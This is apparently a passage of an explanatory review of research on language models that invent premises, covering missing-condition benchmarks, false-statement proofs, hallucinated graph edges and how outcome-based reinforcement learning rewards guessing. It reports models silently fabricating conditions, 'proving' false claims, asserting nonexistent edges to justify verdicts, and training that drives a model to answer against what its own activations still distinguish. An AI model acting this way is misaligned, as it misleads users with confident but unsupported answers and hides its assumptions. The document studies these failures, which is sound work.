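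Later collections also weaken conditions without removing them. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems so that they became unanswerable. One rewrite replaces "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with a set of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of the rewrites correct, so the test set contains only problems that people had verified. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, include a problem about a contest in which correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them, but the rewritten version no longer says how many. A model that reports how many answers were correct has to invent the point values.

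### The blackboard problem

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers, beginning with 1, on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The researchers deleted "beginning with 1" from the problem and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers, running from a to a + 17, although the problem doesn't state this. The denominator in the given average, 35 7/17, may have suggested it. With 18 numbers, the 17 left after one is erased add up to 602. If the erased number is a + m, then m = 17a − 449. Because m must lie between 0 and 17, a is 27 and m is 10, so the model answered 37. Its algebra is correct, but the answer depends on the assumed count.

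The denominator actually gives less information. If there are n numbers, the remaining n − 1 have the sum 602(n − 1)/17. This must be a whole number, and 602 is not divisible by 17, so n − 1 is a multiple of 17. The possible values of n are therefore 18, 35, 52, 69, 86 and so on. To find the first number, a, note that the average of the remaining numbers is largest if the smallest number is erased, when it equals a + n/2. It is smallest if the largest number is erased, when it equals a + n/2 − 1. So

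a + n/2 − 1 ≤ 602/17 ≤ a + n/2,

which means that a + n/2 lies between about 35.41 and 36.41. For each n, only one whole number a satisfies this. When n is 86, a is already −7, and it falls further as n grows. Exactly four cases with positive integers remain.

| Numbers written | First number | Sum of all | Sum after erasing | Erased number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 | 639 | 602 | 37 |
| 35 | 18 | 1,225 | 1,204 | 21 |
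| 52 | 10 | 1,846 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 | 2,415 | 2,408 | 7 |

The answer to the original problem is 7, because only the last case begins with 1. The model's premise led it to a different case, so its answer is wrong even if the reader assumes the original wording.

Shi and colleagues also trained a version of the model on a mixture that included unanswerable problems, and it replied "I don't know". It was right to refuse, but it gave a wrong reason, that infinitely many combinations of first number and count fit the average. Only four combinations fit when the integers must be positive. There would be infinitely many if the integers could be negative, since every n in the list would then give one. If a test only counts refusals, this response is scored as fully correct despite the error.

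### Reasoning models wrote more and often abstained less

Fan and colleagues tested seven reasoning models and five other models, all from 2024 or early 2025. They measured response length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They counted a response as an abstention if it identified the gap and then declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table gives results for nine of the models on the GSM8K problems.

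| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Abstention, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | no | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | no | 216 | 210 | 47.8% |
| o1 | yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | yes | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
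| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote between 1.7 and 4.4 times as much when a premise was missing, while the other models wrote slightly less. The extra text did not generally lead to more abstention. On the harder MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from 3,200 tokens to 7,268, while GPT-4o's stayed below 500. Abstention was also less common on these problems. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 abstained on 15.4% of the shortened versions and o3-mini on 11.5%, a difference of only about two problems out of 58.

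Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking and that ordinary models do much better, but their figures support a weaker claim. On the GSM8K problems, the reasoning model o1 abstained most often, and the ordinary models failed to abstain about half the time. Abstention rates also varied widely with the type of gap. When the question didn't match the body of the problem, GPT-4o abstained 96% of the time, o1 99% and DeepSeek-R1 84%. On the formulas with unassigned variables, GPT-4o abstained 70% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 6%.

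The scoring also affects these rates. For the mismatched problems and the formulas, GPT-4o judged the responses under instructions to treat a formula with variables as an answer, so it could mark down a response that correctly left the unknown quantity as a letter. The rates therefore don't distinguish invented premises from legitimate conditional answers. Some responses clearly did invent a premise. Asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, the reasoning model S1.1 considered several meanings of the symbols over dozens of paragraphs, then settled on Greek numerals, in which gamma is 3 and xi is 60, and answered 63.

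Many of the reasoning models' responses mention the missing condition early on. In one problem, Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price. GPT-4o wrote that the discount was needed and offered to finish the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote that the price could not be determined without a discount, but then considered whether 25% might be standard, reread the question and kept reasoning. It eventually gave an answer based on its own assumption.

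To measure this, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each step of a chain of thought for doubt about whether the problem could be solved. On the GSM8K problems, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained such doubt, which first appeared around the second step on average. The other three models in this analysis expressed doubt in 83% to 100% of responses. Fan and colleagues found GPT-4o's judgements somewhat unstable and used three per step, but word counts also support the finding. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response when a premise was missing and about four times when the problem was complete.

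*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separates detection from abstention with a measure called abstention at detection, which is the share of responses that end in abstention among those whose reasoning recognizes the gap. If all of DeepSeek-R1's abstentions in Fan and colleagues' test came from responses that had expressed doubt, its value would be 16.5/95.5, or about 17%. Most of its failures on these problems therefore came after it had written that something might be missing.

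### Newer models still fill the gap

Newer models showed the same failure in tests from 2026, but the results don't support a general rule that more reasoning makes the failure worse. Tong and colleagues built a test of 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises in mathematics, logic and everyday situations. A response scores 100 points if it asks for the missing premise, 75 if it leaves the unknown as a variable and gives a formula, and 50 if it abstains without doing either. It scores 25 if it gives a definite answer but states its assumption, and 0 if it makes up the missing information without saying so.

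Among the existing models tested without further training, GPT-5 had the highest average, at 20 points. Qwen3-235B followed with 12 points when it answered directly, but scored only 7 when it reasoned at length first. Qwen-Plus scored slightly higher with reasoning (7.5) than when it answered directly (6.7). DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.2 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 4.1.

These averages limit how often each model can have silently invented a premise, though they don't give the exact rate. Every response that is not a silent invention earns at least 25 points, so at least 84% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses were silent inventions. For DeepSeek-R1, the minimum is 75%. GPT-5's share could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, because its average of 20 points could come from a few clarifying questions or from many stated assumptions. GPT-5 also judged the responses, and three people who labelled a sample of GPT-5's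 own responses agreed with its labels about 98% of the time.

Son and colleagues tested models on 99 problems with unintentional flaws. Contributors had submitted the problems for *Soohak*, but the organizers rejected them because they had contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the flaw, so just answering "I don't know" fails. No model's average reached 50%. The open model GLM-5 scored highest with 49%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 44%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored 43%, Gemini 3 Pro 41% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. Qwen3-235B scored below 3%.

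The ability to solve hard problems did not carry over to the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30% of the well-posed research-level problems in the same collection and GLM-5 only 10%, yet GLM-5 did better on the flawed problems. When Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort and then its token limit, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 19% to 26% and then to 30%. On the flawed problems, the corresponding share fell from 61% to 53% and then rose to 56%. Qwen3-235B improved on both sets with a higher token limit, though only from 5% to 9% on the flawed problems.

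The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *RealFin* (2026) removed a necessary condition from multiple-choice finance questions and replaced the previously correct option with "None of the above". This new option was correct because none of the specific options followed from the remaining information, but models often picked a specific option anyway.

Models as recent as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 still tend to answer when a problem omits a condition it needs. How reasoning models compare with ordinary ones depends on the model and the test. None of these tests includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

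### False and contradictory conditions

Many tests mix missing conditions with other faults that call for a different response. If a condition is missing, several situations fit the givens, and a solver can describe them or ask which one applies. If the conditions contradict each other, no situation fits and adding a premise can't fix the problem, so a model that answers anyway has to ignore or change a given. If the task is to prove a false statement, the model can refute it, for example with a counterexample.

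Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, tested ten models on FaultyMath, a set of 363 faulty problems. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified the fault in 33% of them. A correct hint that the problem might be faulty raised this to 96%, so the model could often explain the fault but did not look for it unprompted. The 33% is low partly because GPT-4 generated the problems and the researchers kept only those whose fault GPT-4 had missed until it saw an explanation.

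One of these problems states that eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and that fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold also cost $932. It asks for the price of five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold. GPT-4-Turbo answered $5,825, which follows exactly from the equations, with gold at $1,398 an ounce and feathers at minus $233 a pound. The model ignored the unstated convention that prices are positive, but it did not need to invent a premise to get this answer.

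The paper's opening example shows how easily people fill gaps too. Lily receives 3 cookies from a friend, eats 5 for breakfast and then receives 3 more. Rahman and colleagues call the problem flawed because Lily can't eat 5 cookies if she had only 3, but nothing in the problem rules out her having some already. If she started with k cookies, where k is at least 2, she now has k + 1. The conditions are consistent, but the number she started with is missing.

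Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, criticize earlier tests for using ambiguous or contradictory questions, and use clear but false statements instead. They took 504 problems from 2025 competitions and had a model turn each into a plausible false statement, which an olympiad medallist then checked. For example, a problem to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root became one to prove that it has none. GPT-5 produced a supposed proof of the false statement in 29% of cases, the lowest rate of ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70%.

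These rates cover more than invented premises. No valid proof of a false statement exists, so each supposed proof contains an error, but that error may be a faulty inference or a miscalculation rather than an invented premise. The user also supplies the false claim, so the model may be deferring to them. For some models, the rate depended on the problem's difficulty. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 22% of those it could solve in their original form and 48% of those it couldn't. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were nearly equal, at 42% and 43%.

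Models from 2026 still have this problem. One MathArena test contains 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models frequently claim to prove such statements, although the strongest model, GPT-5.5, scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

### The case for filling the gap

All these tests treat an unqualified answer to an incomplete problem as a failure. But in ordinary communication, people leave things out because they expect others to fill them in. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using instructions for building with coloured blocks. If an instruction asks for three blue blocks and then for a stack of "two blocks" next to them, people usually infer that these are blue too. When the speaker omitted only details that the context supplied, GPT-5.1 made the expected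 inference in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89%.

In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking and then building correctly therefore earned 5 points. A model that guessed correctly with probability p could expect 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, which is more than 5 only if p is greater than 3/4. Guessing was better with the cooperative speaker, but asking was better with a second speaker, for whom the usual inference was right in only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions. The models' confidence ratings reflected this difference, but they did not act on it efficiently, as some asked too many questions whoever was speaking and others kept guessing.

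The same calculation applies to mathematics, though the consequences are harder to estimate. One of Tong and colleagues' examples defines [n] as the sum of the positive factors of n, but only for n less than 10, and asks for 11. The definition doesn't cover 11, so by their criteria the problem has no answer. Most readers would suspect a mistake and apply the definition anyway, which gives [11] = 12 and then [12] = 28. In a research problem, however, the restriction might be essential.

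Badly worded problems may also be so common that a solver that stopped at every one would be little use. Igor Rivin's undated blog post *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful* describes running nearly 200 problems from a commercial research-mathematics test through an automatic validator. Mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems, but the validator flagged more than half as not well-posed. About a third of the flagged problems lacked a necessary symbol or piece of data, about half had ambiguities that could affect the answer, and most of the rest had only typing errors or were deliberately loose.

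Rivin presents the figures as preliminary, and a second mathematician had not yet checked the cases where the reference answer seemed wrong. The post also promotes a validation tool that Rivin helped build. A stricter reader flags more problems, so the figure may partly reflect the validator's standards. An outside organization flagged only about 5% of a random sample from Son and colleagues' collection, including some problems that its evaluators had misunderstood.

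Rivin disagrees with the defenders of gap-filling. One problem asks for a property of the equation dY/dz = AY, then gives a large matrix after the word "where" without writing "A =" in front of it. Rivin argues that a careful reader would ask what the matrix stands for, and objects that models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 silently take it to be A. But this reading is very likely right, and asking would delay the user for little benefit. A solver who writes "taking the matrix to be A" avoids the delay and still shows the user what the answer depends on.

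A stated assumption can also tell the reader more than a refusal. Tong and colleagues give a definite answer with a stated assumption half as many points as a plain abstention. On the three-values problem, "10, if the degree is at most 2" would therefore score lower than "the problem can't be solved as stated", although it contains the same warning and probably the number the user wanted. Their ranking reflects a preference about how models should behave, which they don't test with users. For the blackboard problem, the most useful response would list 7, 21, 37 and 40 and ask whether the numbers begin with 1. This response would get no reward in Shi and colleagues' training, which rewards only "I don't know" for such problems.

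This defence covers assumptions that the reader either shares or can see. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models disclose such assumptions, using factual questions rather than mathematics. They removed the main subject from 142 questions, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 34% of the time. The models attempted 471 answers, but stated whom or what they had assumed the question was about, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of them (6%).

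## Do models invent conditions even when the problem is complete?

Models also invent conditions when a problem is complete. The clearest evidence comes from graph colouring, where the problem lists every relevant fact and a reader can check each claim against the list. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. The task is to give every vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, or to say that this is impossible. With eight vertices and four colours, there are only 65,536 ways to assign the colours, so a simple program can check them all.

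### A graph with one edge missing

A problem might give five vertices, numbered 0 to 4, and four colours, and list an edge for every pair of vertices except (3,4). Vertices 0, 1 and 2 all share edges with each other, so they need three different colours, say red, green and blue. Vertices 3 and 4 each share an edge with all three, which leaves only yellow for both. No edge joins 3 and 4, so both can be yellow and the graph can be coloured.

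A solver who believes that the edge (3,4) exists must reach the opposite answer, "impossible". Every vertex would then share an edge with every other, so the five vertices would need five colours. The argument is valid but relies on an invented premise.

The three-values problem doesn't specify the polynomial's degree, but the list of edges is complete, so an extra edge contradicts the problem statement. No convention or guess about what the user meant could justify adding one.

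Each edge adds a condition that a colouring must meet, so an invented edge can make a colourable graph seem impossible to colour, but not the other way round. A solver that overlooks a real edge may accept an invalid colouring, even for a graph that has no valid one. The type of wrong answer is therefore a clue to the mistake behind it.

### Five hundred graphs in two wordings

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models from late 2024 to spring 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. They ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and Grok 3 Mini Beta at low and high, for a total of nine configurations.

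The main test has 500 problems with eight vertices and four colours. The graphs are random, with 50 for each number of edges from 14 to 23, out of a possible 28, and 306 of the 500 are colourable. Each problem has a mathematical wording, which lists numbered vertices and edges, and a "friends" wording, which lists friendships among eight people, from Alice to Heather, who will each wear a shirt in one of four colours and don't want to match a friend. Heyman and Zylberberg asked every question five times in each wording, so each configuration made 1,530 attempts at colourable problems per wording.

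On graphs with four vertices and two colours, no configuration was wrong more than 2% of the time. On the eight-vertex graphs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong answers to more than 10% of the colourable problems in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the mathematical wording and two and five, respectively, in the friends wording. Apart from those five errors by Grok 3 Mini, most of every configuration's errors were answers that a colourable graph could not be coloured.

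Heyman and Zylberberg had seen this pattern before and explained it differently. Their earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), attributed the errors of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to exploring too few possible colourings. Both models had erred more on graphs that are hard to colour one vertex at a time without revising earlier choices. But those graphs also tend to have more edges. Among graphs with the same number of edges, both models did better on the ones that should have required more search. The researchers can't explain this reversal, but it counts against their first explanation.

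### Finding the false edges

Heyman and Zylberberg arrived at the second explanation by reading DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, where the chain of thought sometimes included an edge that the prompt did not list. To count such cases, they wrote programs that search a response for claims about particular edges, then checked the apparent false claims by hand. Because the programs can miss a claim, the counts are approximate minimums.

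They could search full chains of thought only for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini, since the other models' chains are hidden. For Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and o3-mini at high effort, they searched the explanations that accompanied wrong "impossible" answers. The explanations from o1-mini and the two lower settings of o3-mini were not detailed enough to search.

They then added the invented edges to the graph and checked whether "impossible" would have been the right answer. The table shows the two highest shares they report and the lowest. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the same cases as a share of all 1,530 attempts.

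| Model and wording | Wrong "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges existed | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friends | 16 | 15 (94%) | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematical | 39 | 33 (85%) | 2.2% |
| Grok 3 Mini (low effort), mathematical | 143 | 17 (12%) | 1.1% |

Measured over all attempts, Grok 3 Mini invented harmful edges at a rate close to Gemini's, so its low share does not mean that it invented fewer than the others. It also gave 126 wrong "impossible" answers that the detected edges do not explain. Gemini's figure is less certain than it looks because the model sometimes repeated a response word for word when asked the same question again, so some of its 16 wrong answers may be copies.

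The paper's abstract attributes a significant fraction of every model's errors to invented edges. Calling 12% significant is generous, and the paper reports no counts of invented edges for o1-mini or the two lower settings of o3-mini.

Many responses with an invented edge still gave the right answer. In some, the model corrected its mistake, so the solution was sound. In the others, the solution was unsound, but the answer was right because the extra edge did not change whether the graph was colourable.

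Overlooked edges are harder to count than invented ones because an omission leaves no sentence to search for. Heyman and Zylberberg infer from the error pattern that overlooked edges are much rarer. This is plausible but not certain, because a model that has found a colouring can check it against the list of edges and discover one it overlooked. A verdict of "impossible" is harder to check, so errors caused by invented edges may go uncorrected more often, even if models make both mistakes equally often.

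### Problems built around one edge

A false edge in the text does not prove that the answer depended on it. The model might have decided for some other reason that the colouring was impossible, then asserted the edge to support that answer.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check proposed graph colourings and point out any mistakes. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. To name a fault in a correct colouring, it typically picked two vertices of the same colour that had no edge between them and claimed that they were connected. When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, it still rejected 71 of the 118.

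Heyman and Zylberberg tested whether invented edges cause wrong answers by using the fact that the models invented some edges more often than others. The graphs were generated at random without favoring any vertex, so every pair of vertices should lack an edge about equally often. Yet the models generally invented the edge (6,7) most often, followed by (5,6) and, less often, (5,7). When the problem was worded in terms of friends, the models most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people in the list.

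The researchers then generated two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, each with 20 to 23 edges. The first set was otherwise random. In the second, the adversarial set, edge (6,7) had to be absent, and adding it had to make the graph impossible to colour. As in the five-vertex example, every valid colouring of these graphs gives vertices 6 and 7 the same colour, because a colouring that gave them different colours would still be valid with the edge added. If models answer "impossible" because they treat (6,7) as present, they should fail more often on the adversarial set. The choice of critical edge should not matter if models reach that answer in some other way and invented edges appear only in the justification.

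For almost every model and wording, the error rate rose from the original colourable problems to the new random set, and again to the adversarial set. The pattern was less clear only for configurations that made few errors. This test uses only final answers, so it also covers the models that hide their reasoning. The results agreed where the researchers could search the reasoning text. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort, invented edges explained few of the wrong "impossible" answers on the original problems but a much larger share on the adversarial ones.

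The first increase is weak evidence because the new random graphs have more edges on average and could be harder for other reasons. The second is stronger evidence because both new sets have the same numbers of edges. However, the sets differ in more than the position of the critical edge. A graph with several critical absent edges is more likely to have (6,7) among them, so choosing graphs where (6,7) is critical tends to select tightly constrained ones. A stricter control would keep the adversarial graphs and only renumber their vertices, so that the critical edge became, say, (0,1). If the errors then fell, only the numbering could be responsible.

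It is also unclear why (6,7) is special. The sample prompts list edges in ascending order, so (6,7) would come last if it were present. The models may have trouble with high numbers, with the last vertices or with the end of the list. The same bias appears when the problem is worded in terms of friends, with names instead of numbers, which suggests that digits are not essential. Shuffling the list while keeping the numbers would distinguish the other two explanations.

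### More effort and larger graphs

Errors by both o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini fell sharply as reasoning effort increased. On problems with a missing premise, by contrast, longer reasoning often failed to produce more abstention. One likely reason is that a model can correct an invented edge by rereading the prompt, but after confirming that a premise is missing, it still has to choose how to respond.

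The problem persisted at high effort. Because o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made so few errors at this setting, Heyman and Zylberberg gave them 500 larger problems, with 12 vertices, six colours and between 47 and 56 edges. Half of the graphs were colourable. The error rates were still no more than a few percent, but they were much higher than on the eight-vertex graphs. In most errors, the model again said that a colourable graph was impossible to colour. Most of these answers would have been right if the invented edges had existed, except for Grok 3 Mini in the mathematical wording, where this was true of only 9 of 24.

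The most commonly invented edge was now (10,11), or Kathy and Larry in the friends wording. The bias moved to the last two vertices when the graph size changed, so it isn't specific to the numbers 6 and 7.

### Confusing the prompt with the chain of thought

The prompt listed all the true edges and was short enough to remain available to the model throughout. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that reasoning models may not distinguish well between information in the prompt and the less reliable statements in their own unfinished chain of thought. If so, a model might mention an edge tentatively or by mistake and later treat it as if the problem had listed it. They propose marking the two kinds of text differently inside the model, much as models already encode each token's position.

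The idea is reasonable, and something similar happened in the conversation about the tree, where Qwen3-4B assumed a diameter and later treated the resulting volume as given. But none of the colouring experiments tests it. Researchers could test it directly by comparing models with and without such a marker or, without new training, check where each false edge first appears in a chain of thought. If the edge starts as a supposition, such as "if 6 and 7 were adjacent", and later becomes a fact, the explanation fits. If the first mention already presents the edge as part of the problem, the model has misread the list, and confusion with its own text can at most explain why the mistake persists.

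The hypothesis also doesn't explain the preference for the last vertices, so Heyman and Zylberberg add the conjecture that models represent numbers or orderings in a way that makes later items easier to mix up.

Models may also invent some conditions because they remember a similar problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) studied altered versions of familiar puzzles, on which models often fail. A model could carry a condition from the familiar version into its solution. Random graphs have no familiar version, so such recall can hardly explain the false edges. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two mechanisms based on training: memorized knowledge overrides the context, or a chain of steps that the model has often followed collapses into a shortcut. Neither obviously predicts a bias towards the last two vertices of a new graph.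 Other causes may operate while a model reasons, and a test on a single type of problem can't rule them out.

### Path-finding and later models

Models make the same kind of mistake when they look for a path through a graph. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models a list of one-way edges and asked for a path from one vertex to another, where a path always existed. The ordinary models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, used edges that were not in the list in more than half of their responses in some settings, and the reasoning models did so much less often.

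The researchers also read 40 of DeepSeek-R1's failed chains of thought on very large graphs. In 20 of them the model gave a wrong path, and 16 of these contained an invented edge. In the other 20 it wrongly concluded that there was no path. Only 2 of these contained an invented edge, while 15 left out a necessary edge at some intermediate step. This fits the logic of the task, since an extra edge can create a path but can't destroy one. In colouring, an extra edge can only destroy solutions. The share of errors that involve an invented condition therefore depends on which wrong answers researchers read, and Heyman and Zylberberg's highest shares come from the kind of wrong answer that an invented edge produces.

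Models can invent vertices as well as edges. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which models sort the vertices of a graph into communities. InstructGLM, a model specialized for graphs, consistently assigned about 500 vertices to communities when the graph had only 50 to 100. The researchers suspect it had learned from graphs of a different size. Their scoring ignores the extra vertices.

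Tests from 2026 show that newer models still make mistakes with graphs, but they don't give a rate of invented edges to compare with the one from 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a graph-colouring task and lists overlooked conflicts and invalid colourings among the typical failures, which point to neglected edges more than to invented ones. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, applying the right method incorrectly accounted for 89% of GPT-5's failures and 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's on the harder group of problems. This category includes miscounted edges and mislabelled parts of a graph, so it could also include invented edges, but they aren't counted separately.

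Some newer models can also reconstruct a graph that the prompt never describes as a graph. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models sets of logical formulas, 70 of which were unlabelled colouring problems. Gemini 3.1 recognized more than a dozen of these as colouring problems, and in the example the paper describes, it worked out the graph and its colouring constraints from the formulas alone.

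## How does training reward a guessed premise?

Mathematical training usually rewards a model for matching the answer key but not for pointing out that a problem has no definite answer. This scoring rule may therefore be one cause of invented premises. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that such rules encourage models to guess. The paper is mainly about facts, so only part of its reasoning applies to premises.

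### The scoring argument

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect p points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Two of the nine, MATH and Omni-MATH, consist of competition mathematics.

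A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 70% chance it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.

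Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold a model should meet before answering. Some exams for people already work similarly, including the American Mathematics Competitions, which have penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks.

### From facts to premises

A second argument in the same paper concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. It links generating valid text to recognizing it. Imagine a test that mixes valid responses with an equal number of random errors. A language model can serve as a classifier on this test if a response counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that rarely generated errors would give them low probabilities and would classify well. A model that classifies badly must therefore generate errors, and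 Kalai and colleagues show that, roughly,

generation error rate ≳ 2 × misclassification rate.

The exact version subtracts two corrections, one for poor calibration and one for the number of valid responses relative to the number of errors. Both are small for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern distinguishes the right date from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

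The birthday estimate does not apply to invented premises. No training text could have supplied the degree of P in the three-values problem, and the prompt shows that it is missing. The error is more like another of the paper's examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contained all the necessary information, but the model processed it incorrectly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably, so this kind of error is not inevitable.

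The general inequality allows for prompts, and a reader can count a solution with an invented premise as an error. But there are many valid ways to write a solution, so the second correction may be large enough to make the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the response, such as misreading a question about phones that was meant to be about land lines. Whether the three-values problem was meant to involve a quadratic is context of this kind.

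The scoring argument carries over better because it depends only on how many points each response earns. However, p is the probability that the answer matches the key, not the probability that the premise has support. If 90% of problem writers who give three values intend a quadratic, the answer 10 is worth giving even with a penalty of 3 points. A grader who compares only final answers would give "10" and "10, assuming that the degree is at most 2" the same score, so the model gains nothing by stating the assumption.

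### What an outcome reward leaves out

The step from test scores to mathematical training is partly inference. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model answers the same problem several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a training set contains the three-values problem with the answer 10, because its author forgot to copy the degree. In eight attempts, the model assumes a quadratic and answers 10 three times, and says five times that the givens do not determine the answer. If answering 10 earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average is 3/8. The three guesses are 5/8 above it and the five correct objections are 3/8 below it, so the update makes the guess more likely.

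Few training problems may have such flaws, but the rest also encourage guessing. Each of them has an answer in the key, so the model never earns a reward for stopping because a condition seems to be missing. If it learns from this that every problem has an answer, then assuming the usual condition is a natural way to reach an answer when a problem leaves that condition out.

On a complete problem, an outcome reward discourages some invented premises. A model that assumes P is quadratic in the functional equation reports only x² and gets no reward, because the full list of solutions is longer. A model also gets no reward if it invents an edge that makes a colourable graph seem impossible to colour. But in the remainder problem, the same quadratic assumption leads to the right answer and gets full reward. If a general argument reached the right answer in 70% of attempts and an unjustified special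 case did so in 90%, training on outcomes alone would favour the special case.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a related situation in logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. In a simplified example, p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3, so the goal p4 can be derived. The researchers then change the last rule so that p4 follows from p6 instead. No fact or rule establishes p6, so any claimed derivation of p4 must assume something that is not given.

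On these altered puzzles, the model always earned 0.6 points for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. For the correct answer, "underivable", it earned r points, but only if it also correctly listed everything that does follow. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters got this list right in 77% of its attempts, and before reinforcement learning it correctly identified about 99% of the altered puzzles. With r = 0.621, answering "underivable" was worth 0.77 × 0.621 = 0.48 points on average, less than the 0.6 for "derivable". After 100 training steps, the model called every altered puzzle derivable, and a second run ended the same way. With r = 0.831, answering "underivable" was worth 0.64 points on average, and two runs ended with 94% and 96% of the altered puzzles correctly identified.

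The researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims, so this experiment shows what such a reward can do, not how often ordinary training has the same effect. It also suggests that a model can still represent a distinction internally when its answers no longer reflect it. Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. In ten models that had come to answer "derivable" for almost every puzzle, the same classifier still ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

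### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

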